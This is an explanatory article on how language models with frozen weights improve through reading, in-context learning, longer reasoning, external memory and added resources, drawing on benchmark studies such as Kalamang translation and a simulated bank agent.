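# How AI systems can improve without further training: reading, reasoning and acquiring resources

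## What does it mean for an AI system to improve without gradient descent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and "agents" (systems that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps) around such models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside its neural network, of which a large model has billions. Developers set the weights during training, using a procedure called gradient descent, and most of a model's abilities come from this training. But the same model, with its weights unchanged, will do better at a task if it has the right document, more time to work, or a budget and a faster machine. How far this kind of improvement can go matters for forecasts of AI progress and for safety, because developers do much of their testing and safety training before release.

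### How gradient descent sets the weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining, the first stage of training, as computationally expensive runs in which models learn from massive amounts of data. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The training program computes an error, which is large if the true next word got a low probability. It then uses calculus to find the slope of the error for each weight, which shows which way a small change would reduce the error, and how steeply. The full list of slopes is the gradient. The program changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process on the next stretch of text.

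A toy model with a single weight *w* can illustrate one step of gradient descent. The model assigns probabilities to "Paris" and "Lyon" as the next word after "The capital of France is". It gives Paris the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), which is 0.5 at *w* = 0. The usual measure of error, −ln *p*, is then 0.69, and its slope with respect to *w* is *p* − 1, or −0.5. The slope is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. This raises the probability of Paris to 0.62 and lowers the error to 0.47. Real training does this to all the weights at once, over many passages, with a far smaller step size.

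Reinforcement learning usually comes later and also uses gradient descent, but the model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than from answers supplied by text. A verifier, which is anything that checks whether an answer is right, scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on such training, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as typical verifiers. GRPO, a widely used variant, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, scoring 1 each, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the attempts provide no signal for changing the weights.

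The toy model shows why that last case matters. If "Paris" earns a reward of 1 and "Lyon" earns 0, the average reward is *p* and its slope is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 when the model produces the right answer half the time, but only about 0.001 when it does so once in a thousand tries. In the second case, pretraining on a text that contains the answer would give a slope of 0.999. Reinforcement learning therefore provides little training signal until the model already produces the right answer occasionally.

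After training, developers normally freeze the model. *SoftModel* (2026) describes the standard life of a neural network as two phases, one in which training updates the weights and one in which they stay constant in service. A conversation with a frozen model changes none of its weights. One reason for freezing is interference. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) explains that a network holds everything it has learned in one set of weights, so an update meant to improve its mathematics also alters the weights it uses for creative writing and coding, and may damage both. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives an administrative reason, which it calls the binding one. Benchmark reports, reviews by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once its weights change.

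### What success depends on besides the weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | *c*), the probabilities of its possible outputs given its weights θ and the preceding text *c*, called the context. Experience can therefore change later behaviour through θ or through *c*. The context window limits the length of *c*, so anything that doesn't fit has to be kept in external memory (notes, documents, records of past attempts) until the relevant part is loaded. Memory that is only ever added to soon becomes a problem because, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out, the context of an append-only memory lengthens in proportion to the number of examples stored.

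For a whole system at work on a task, two more entries are needed. One is inference compute, the computation that a trained model spends while in use. The other covers what the system can act with, that is, tools, money and machines. So, roughly:

success on a task = *f*(weights, context, inference compute, tools and other resources)

Gradient descent changes only the weights. Reading changes the context, longer reasoning uses more inference compute, and gaining resources changes what the system can use. On this view, capability belongs to the whole system, not just the weights.

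The entries overlap. A search engine is a tool, but it is used to bring text into the context. A long chain of reasoning is also text in the context, but the model writes it itself. It makes most sense to count that as inference compute, since nothing has come in from outside.

The software that manages all this is called the harness. It gives the model its tools, controls what goes into the context and runs the model in a loop. Estimates of how much the choice of harness matters vary widely. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting records. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The largest effect on any one model was a drop of 9.2 percentage points from its own average. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents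 Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a much larger effect on a set of software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in the SWE-agent harness and 34% in a generalist one, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. The results probably differ because SWE-agent is a specialist tool for repairing code, whereas *ShellBench* compared five finished products on tasks that none of them targets in particular. A harness that suits the task badly can halve a model's score, but among decent harnesses the choice of model matters more.

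More familiar categories cause confusion because they mix methods that use gradient descent with methods that don't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. They use the heading "post-training" for both further refinement of models, which often involves gradient descent, and extra computing power at the time of use, which does not. The survey by Davidson and colleagues has the same mixture. Toolformer, one of their cases, learned to use a calculator and a search engine through fine-tuning, a short additional round of training by gradient descent that used about 0.1% of the original compute. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt involves no training, and they estimate that it was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on one language benchmark. They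 took such figures from other people's experiments and were not very confident in any single one.

### Eliciting, acquiring and scaling

An AI system can get better results without gradient descent in different ways. In the restaurant task from *ShellBench*, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right venue, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the answer did not name the files the choice was based on. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for that reason in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and one of nine in OpenClaw. The weights were the same in both, and the model plainly had the skill. A harness or instruction that gets the model to name the files is *eliciting* an ability it already has. If the model had needed the rules of a booking system that appeared nowhere in its training data, a manual in the context would have let it *acquire* knowledge it lacked. Running a thousand copies to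 book a thousand dinners is *scaling*, which gets more done at the same level of skill.

It is hard to distinguish eliciting a capability from acquiring one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) places a problem inside a model's boundary if the model would solve it at least once given unlimited attempts, so training expands capability only if it adds a problem from outside. This definition is clear but hard to use, because a language model gives almost any string of text some probability above zero, and with unlimited attempts nearly every problem with a writable answer falls inside. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make this objection to strict mathematical support and propose "accessible support" instead, meaning the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget.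 The boundary then depends on the budget, which seems acceptable provided that anyone who claims a new capability also states how many attempts the old model had.

Li and Liu also show how much a model's performance can improve without any new ability. Much reinforcement learning penalizes the model, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the odds between two answers are the original odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward. Suppose a right answer starts out a thousand times less likely than a common wrong one, with Δ = 1 and β = 0.1. The odds are multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, so the right answer becomes about 22 times more likely than the wrong one. On a test, the model would seem to go from almost no ability to near mastery, though it could have produced the right answer all along.

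Experiments suggest that much reinforcement learning works this way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level maths problems that a small model failed before training but solved after it. When the untrained version was sampled 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, though some of those answers may have been right by luck despite bad reasoning. Verma comes to a similar view from runs on one or a few GPUs. But the maths study also found that accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, which the paper interprets as a modest real gain in reasoning. *KARL* (2026), which studies agents that work through knowledge tasks in many steps, reports that the trained model does better with two attempts than the original does with sixteen. This counts against pure elicitation, but not decisively,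 because sixteen attempts is far fewer than the 64 used in the maths study.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer to the dispute depends on what the original model can already do. If the model sometimes produces full solutions, training makes them more likely. If it has the component skills but never combines them, composition is the bottleneck, and if it lacks the components, it must acquire them. In Qu's tests on three small models, mastery of the components did not guarantee that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine them.

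It follows that "it only elicits what was already there" is a weak reason to dismiss a gain made without training, because a fair part of training would fall to the same charge. At first sight the claims look like this:

| What changes | By what means | What the gain appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gradient descent | Acquiring in pretraining; often eliciting in reinforcement learning |
| Context | Reading, notes, memory | Acquiring, and some eliciting |
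| Inference compute | Longer reasoning, more attempts | Mostly eliciting |
| Tools, money, machines | Gaining resources | Mostly scaling |

The second row is the most direct candidate for adding something new, since a document can contain facts that were in no training data. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks, though the count alone doesn't show whether it gained new knowledge or made better use of what it had. The entry for inference compute is the least certain. Drawing many answers and keeping the best one is elicitation almost by definition. But a long derivation can arrive at a result that was in no training text, and Li and Liu list search among the ways to expand what a model can reach. Resources can buy documents and computation, so scaling can turn into either of the others.

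### Borderline cases

Some cases are borderline. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on the task at hand while the model is in use. It counts as training because it uses gradient descent, even though it happens in deployment. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for agents to cover lasting updates to the harness, the weights or both, so it can happen with or without training. An AI system that earns money and spends it on training a successor gains resources without gradient descent, then uses them for gradient descent.

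A deeper objection is that all of these routes depend on training. Gradient descent produced the ability to learn from a page of text and to reason at length, and a randomly initialised network gains nothing from a textbook. So "without gradient descent" can only mean without *further* gradient descent. The test is whether the weights changed between the worse performance and the better one, regardless of where the ability to improve came from. Humans are in much the same position, since genes build a brain that can learn to read but don't contain the knowledge it gets from books.

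That comparison brought the question into writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed several alignment proposals through imagined dialogues. In one, his opponent argues that each gradient step can make a system a little more capable and a little better aligned, so enough training with the right objective will achieve both. Soares replied that this assumes all the gains come from training. He expected "many of the cognitive gains to come from elsewhere", much as a huge number of modern human abilities lie in culture and textbooks rather than in genomes. He did not say in that passage what "elsewhere" would be for a machine. In another dialogue he argued that if a system's recent gains did not come from gradient descent, its developers might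 not be able to correct the accompanying faults by further training, or at least not easily and quickly.

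## How can a model with fixed weights learn from what it reads?

Soares's comparison with textbooks can be applied literally to machines. A model with a textbook in its context window often gets better at the subject, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier text to later text, explains much of how a model can learn this way while its weights stay fixed.

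### How attention works

Most large language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers and simpler feed-forward layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights to get three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the layer scores every earlier token by multiplying the current token's query and the earlier token's key number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer adds up the earlier tokens' values in these proportions and adds the total to the current token's vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

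Training fixes the matrices, but the share of attention each word receives depends on the text. If a story mentions a boat named Heron on its first page, then the words "the boat was named" on the tenth page can draw on the value of "Heron", and the model will predict a name it could not have got from its weights. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices.

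### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the simplest known circuit for in-context learning, which needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text introduces a character named "Zorvath Quill" and later mentions "Zorvath" again. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so the vector for "Quill" contains a trace of "Zorvath". At the second "Zorvath", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, produces a query that matches this trace. The head therefore attends mostly to "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. After A B … A, the circuit predicts B. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, which is why the paper identifies induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

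Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, models with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads and, at the same time, got much better at using context. The researchers measured this by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced the benefit from context. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. The researchers also hypothesize that similar heads match things that only resemble A and B, and that this accounts for most in-context learning.

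Later work counts against the broader hypothesis. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights and gave them prompts with ten worked examples of a task. They found that "function vector" heads mattered most. These heads produce a vector that represents the task, and adding this vector to the model's computation can make it do the task with no examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the top function vector heads stayed intact. Most of the conflict comes from measuring in-context learning differently, since induction heads do affect the error at the 500th token. The two mechanisms also seem related, because many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training. Yin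 and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the context length.

### Gradient descent inside attention

Literal copying can't explain how a model continues a numerical pattern. If the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the right answer for 3 is presumably 6, a number that appears nowhere in the context. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a linear attention layer, which leaves out softmax, can get this answer by arithmetic identical to a step of gradient descent.

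Take ordinary gradient descent first. The model to train is *y* = *wx*, with *w* starting at 0 and a step size of 0.2. The error is half the sum of the squared mistakes:

*E*(*w*) = ½[(*w* × 1 − 2)² + (*w* × 2 − 4)²]

Its slope at *w* = 0 is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. The new weight is 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention layer can process the same examples. The keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying each value by its score and adding gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scaling by 0.2 gives 6.

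The answers agree because both procedures compute 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3. Gradient descent computes the part before the 3 first and stores the result, 2, as a weight, whereas attention multiplies each example by 3 as it goes and never stores that weight. One step gives exactly the right answer only because the step size, 0.2, happens to equal 1/(1² + 2²). With a step size of 0.1, both methods would give 3. If *w* started at a value other than 0, the attention values would have to be the errors in the starting weight's predictions instead of the raw outputs.

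The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of newly generated problems of this kind, with ten examples each. The trained layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction. Stacks of layers behaved like several steps, with a correction that improved on plain gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved the result in its title for a single layer of linear attention.

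Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a more general account, which covers ordinary softmax attention and any text. They look at what the attention layer passes to the feed-forward layer above it. Let this vector be *a* without the context and *a* + δ with it, and let *W* be the feed-forward layer's first weight matrix. With the context, the layer computes *W*(*a* + δ). It would get exactly the same result without the context if its weights were *W* + Δ*W*, where

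Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Suppose, using single numbers in place of vectors, that the weight *W* is 3 and its input *a* is 2. If the context raises *a* to 2.5, the output is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. A weight of 3.75 would produce the same output from the original input of 2, so the context has the same effect as adding 0.75 to the weight.

The equation holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of a randomly initialised network, so the equivalence is no evidence that the model has learned anything. The hardware never computes Δ*W*, and because Δ*W* is different for every token, a page of text does not amount to one fixed edit of the model. Dherin and colleagues also express the changes as gradient descent, with each token as a data point, but they acknowledge that one can write any series of additive changes in that form. Their better evidence is an experiment on linear regression, in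 which the implicit changes closely tracked those made by actual fine-tuning on the same examples.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis for large models trained on natural text. They object that the supporting experiments tested models on the same kind of problem they were trained on, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. They also point out that the hand-built construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the matrices in the language model LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. Finally, gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, as does the sum in the worked example, but language models'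 answers change when the examples in a prompt are rearranged.

Another obstacle is that practical transformers use softmax and the construction does not, as *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out. In the worked example, softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into shares of 0.05 and 0.95. The output before any rescaling would be about 3.9, and no weighted average of 2 and 4 can reach 6. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process.

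A rival account is that the model mostly works out which task the prompt calls for. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that to continue an ordinary document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and that it can treat a list of examples the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the idea in terms of hidden concepts that the model learns in pretraining and that a prompt then evokes.

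Suppose that a model gives a 1% probability to the text being an English–French word list, and that a pair like "sea – la mer" is ten times more likely in such a list than in other text. The odds start at 1 to 99 and each pair multiplies them by ten, so the probability rises from 1% to about 9% after one pair, 50% after two and 91% after three. The examples don't teach the model any French, so in the terms used earlier, they elicit an ability without adding to it.

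Some evidence fits this account well. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. If the models had been learning the relation between question and answer from the examples, random answers should have lowered accuracy much more. But Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested recognising a familiar task separately from learning a new relation, and found that three families of models did both. Larger models and more examples improved the learning of new relations but not recognition, so results from small models and short prompts probably understate how well models can learn new relations.

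*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tests a model trained only on artificial data, which had statistics like those of natural text but contained no actual language. The model then received real text in various languages. Its prediction error started at 8 bits per byte, the rate for guessing among 256 possible values, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. That is like going from 256 equally likely options to between about two and five. Some of the gain must come from repeated words and phrases, which an ordinary file-compression program also exploits, and predicting a language is well short of understanding it. Still, the model can't have been recalling a language it had never seen. The inference account could still hold if the model had learned a very broad range of *possible* languages and then narrowed it down, but in that case inference and learning are hard to tell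 apart.

### From a few examples to thousands

Researchers had noticed in-context learning in GPT-2, and it became a major topic with GPT-3 in 2020, when Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a few examples in the prompt were enough for many tasks, a method called few-shot prompting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese" and a gap for the model to fill with "fromage". It also puts the original threshold for the ability at around 100 billion weights, but Yin and Steinhardt measured it in far smaller models.

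Short context windows once limited the number of examples a prompt could hold. *Structured Prompting* (2022) reported that windows of about 2,048 tokens typically held between 5 and 100 examples, and proposed a way to use 1,000. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) tried up to 2,000, though OPT-350M, a small model in that study, did best with a single example on six of ten datasets. Longer windows have since made it practical to use hundreds or thousands of examples, which is called many-shot prompting.

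More examples don't always help. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% on a set of science questions with 256 examples and 73% with 512, then ran out of memory at 1,024. A smaller Llama model scored only 23% on trivia questions with 1,024 examples, unsurprisingly, since the answer to one trivia question rarely contains the answer to another. The choice of examples also matters. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), a model had eight tries at each of 198 hard science questions. Prompts built from similar questions raised the share it answered correctly at least once from 85.9% to 87.9%, a gain of four questions.

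### Learning a language from one grammar book

Translating Kalamang is a much better test of whether a model has learned something new than translating French, which the model already knows. Kalamang is newly documented and, as *Cartridges* (2025) notes, has virtually no presence on the web. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues published Machine Translation from One Book, a test in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs. Models with the book in context did far better than models without it, and this became a standard example of learning from a textbook.

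The book has about 500 pages, with more than 1,000 translated example sentences scattered through its explanations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations and the examples separately. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose context window could hold the whole book, either all of it, only the explanations or only the examples. They then scored its translations of 100 test sentences out of 100, based on how many short runs of characters and words they shared with a reference translation.

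| Text in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None of the book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book's text, but they alone produced about 85% of the whole book's gain in translating into Kalamang and all of its gain in translating into English. Laying out the examples neatly with word-by-word annotations reduced the whole book's advantage in translating into Kalamang from 3.6 points to 0.7.

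The explanations on their own still raised the score for translation into Kalamang by about half as much as the whole book did. This gain may have come from vocabulary rather than grammar. Aycock and colleagues found that scores across all their prompts closely followed how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt, and the explanations supplied some of those words. A model with a good dictionary and no grammar could have done about as well. Training a small translation model on the same sentences also gave a similar score for translation into Kalamang.

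Results for other languages vary. In *Back to School* (2024), adding a grammar to the other material lowered the score for Chokwe from 28.1 to 26.5 and for Dinka from 25.5 to 24.1, but raised it for Chuvash from 22.9 to 26.6. Gemini could also make some use of grammar when Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a structured summary of the language's features, such as its word order, and kept the examples. This gave the best results at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, up to 3 points higher than the examples alone.

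The Kalamang experiments show a frozen model acquiring knowledge that was not in its weights, but most of that knowledge was vocabulary and patterns from examples. There is only weak evidence that the model learned rules from an explanation and applied them in translation. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may be better at this.

### Other material absent from training

*CL-bench* (2026) directly tests whether models can learn from rules and explanations. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, experts wrote its 1,899 tasks around material such as fictional legal systems, invented game rules and made-up financial instruments. The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7%. Without the material, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, so nearly all of its successes depended on learning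 from the context.

The models usually had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements that answers had to meet and traced 95.5% of them to something in the task or the context, most often an explicit statement. The texts were not especially long, averaging 10,400 tokens. Twelve methods for helping models use the material gave only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. Performance is also poor when the new material includes images. The best of six models on *CLBench-V* scored 0.28 overall.

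Results for programming languages are more mixed. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) tested leading models on 80 problems, all of which the best models solved in Python or JavaScript. Scores were between 0 and 11% in languages such as Brainfuck and Whitespace, which are deliberately awkward and rare in training data, and examples in the prompt did not close the gap. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), however, an agent learned to write Cangjie, an unfamiliar but practical language, by consulting its documentation and running test programs, and it did better than fine-tuned models. This may be partly because Cangjie was designed for people to use, but the agent could also check whether its code worked, which a model with only a few examples in its prompt cannot do.

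### Limits within one context

A model can learn in context only from text that fits in its context window. The Kalamang book was too long for the 128,000-token window of Llama 3.1, the other language model that Aycock and colleagues tested. The model also loses what it has learned in context when the context is cleared, unless the harness has saved it in external memory.

Computation and memory limit how much a model can read well before its context window is full. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 10,000 tokens requires about 50 million comparisons in each head, and a text ten times as long requires about 5 billion, a hundred times as many. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory.

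Models also often use long inputs less well than short ones. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy at looking up stored items fell quickly beyond some tens of thousands. Splitting the input among several copies of a model can help when the task doesn't require connecting information across the whole text.

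Researchers disagree about why models do worse on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks and found that performance fell as inputs got longer, even when the models could recite all the relevant information and the input contained no distractions. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that most earlier studies changed length and content together. It found that neutral filler text did almost no harm to retrieval, and that most of the loss came from statements that competed with the right one. These findings are compatible if finding a fact and reasoning with it are different problems. A long input may make a model worse at using a fact it can still find, while similar-looking passages, which are common in real textbooks and company records, make the fact harder to find.

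Newer models seem to be improving. Epoch AI has agents play a long card game and compresses their context when it reaches a set length, normally 250,000 tokens. Only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly from a higher limit.

Some skills, such as telling two similar voices apart, are hard to teach through text. The nearest evidence comes from tables of data with patterns that nobody has put into words. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested a Qwen language model on "splice", a dataset of DNA sequences to sort into types. Increasing the number of examples in the model's context from 8 to 512 raised its accuracy from 41% to 49%. With the same examples, a random forest, a standard statistical method that builds a new model from the data, improved from 46% to 91%. On another dataset, "sylvine", Qwen stayed at about 60% while the random forest rose from 60% to 91%. The examples contained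 information that the random forest could extract but the language model mostly could not. Extra training on many artificial tables raised the language model's accuracy with 512 examples to 84% on sylvine, but only to 53% on splice.

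## Can what a system reads and records add up over time?

To benefit from a text after the harness has cleared the context, a system has to write something down, find it again later and use it well. Current systems can do this, and they gain a lot when the same tasks repeat. There is much less evidence that they keep improving over long periods of varied work.

### The external-memory loop

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 40 questions about a deliberately confusing database of product reviews. For example, a column named "vrf" records whether a review is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. Agents can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher when they use fewer.

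Suppose an agent gets an early question about the average price of headphones and answers 4,999 dollars. After feedback that the answer is wrong, the agent reviews its work and writes a note, "Electronics prices are in cents, so divide by 100", which the harness stores outside the model. When a later question is about cameras, the harness or the agent searches the stored notes, and this one goes into the context beside the question. The agent now gets the price right with fewer queries, and the result is feedback for the next round.

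Retrieval is easy while the store is small, because the harness can load all of it. A larger store needs a search method. BM25, a standard method, gives rare words more weight and ranks texts by the words they share with the query, so it could miss a note about "electronics" when the question mentions only cameras. Semantic search compares vectors that represent meaning and would be more likely to find the note. Spark, the memory system in *Learning on the Job*, saves each lesson with the question a future agent would probably ask when it needs that lesson.

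### What to store

The simplest thing to keep is the raw record of each attempt, including every action and result. This record is complete but long. In a study of word games, *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the record of five games took up about 5,000 tokens, while the advice a model drew from them took about 240.

Written lessons of that kind go back at least to Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short account of what had gone wrong and read it before trying the same task again. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, stored programs instead. Once a program for a skill had succeeded in the game, Voyager saved it with a description, and later programs could call it. Gains can compound this way, since a program for making a tool can use an existing program for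 gathering wood.

Stored code can also work around a weakness described in the previous section, where a language model failed to find patterns in tables that a standard statistical method could learn. In a sales-forecasting test by Asawa and colleagues, the agent keeps its files from one year to the next. It can save the sales data, fit a statistical model to all of it and keep the fitted model as a file, so the language model doesn't have to find the pattern by reading.

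Documents are the remaining kind of material. People write most of them, such as a company's policies, but an agent can also write its own. In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents explore a website and write a guide to it before they had any task there. An agent later loaded the guide to answer questions about the site.

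### Learning from feedback at a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* tested the whole loop on 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and change the bank's records. It succeeded only if the records ended up exactly right. It attempted every task once before repeating any, and attempted each one four times in total.

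Every version of the agent could search the policy documents, including the baseline, which kept no memory between attempts. The versions with memory started with an empty store and, after each conversation, wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". One version was told only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. The other was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The results for Mistral Large, an open-weights model, were as follows.

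| Feedback after each attempt | Average success per attempt | Solved at least once, of 84 tasks the baseline never solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (no memory) | 6.4% | 0 |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% | 5 |
| Right or wrong, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 22 |

The study's main figures, 2.6 times the baseline's success rate and 22 newly solved tasks, both come from the version that received the correct actions. The version that received only a verdict had 1.6 times the baseline's success rate. The baseline's zero is also slightly misleading, because the 84 tasks are the ones it failed four times. Given four more tries, it would probably solve a few by luck, which might account for some of the five in the second row.

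An obvious objection is that the agent was told the answer and then given the same question again. The paper argues that the agent still has to recognise when a rule applies, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time. Rules written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read the store of rules built by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read Mistral's. The stores evidently hold something more general than a transcript to copy, although these tests still used the same 97 tasks.

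The first pass gives the best evidence on whether the lessons carried over to *new* tasks. By the later tasks on that pass, the agent's store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, so if those lessons had been more widely useful, the agent should have clearly beaten the baseline. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks against the baseline's 6, and Sonnet solved 26 against 22, differences small enough to be chance. On the fourth pass, they solved 23 and 48. Memory therefore helped a great deal with situations that recurred but hardly at all with others. The paper's explanation is that each task depends on its own rule, which is plausible. Memory might help more in a job with more overlap between tasks.

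The study ran each condition only once. Its feedback was always correct, which is rarely true in a real workplace. Employees of the company that makes Spark wrote the study.

### Full records compared with notes

Asawa and colleagues looked for learning that does carry over. (Their benchmark is also known as CL-Bench, but it is separate from the *CL-bench* of invented rules and legal systems in the previous section.) It has six tests, each a series of 12 to 120 problems that share some hidden regularity. Besides the database and the sales forecasts, they include poker against opponents with fixed habits and finding the occupied channels in a radio band. Each system does the problems in sequence, keeping what it has learned, and also does each one from a fresh start. The measure of learning is

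gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On the database test, for example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.55 out of 1 with experience and 0.21 without. It gained about 0.35 out of a possible 0.80, or 44%.

The simplest form of memory keeps the whole history in the context. The others were a notepad that the model edits itself, Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE, which updates a "playbook" after every problem. Average gains over the six tests were:

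| Memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | not tested |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| ACE | 8.6% | not tested |
| Maker's own coding agent (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |

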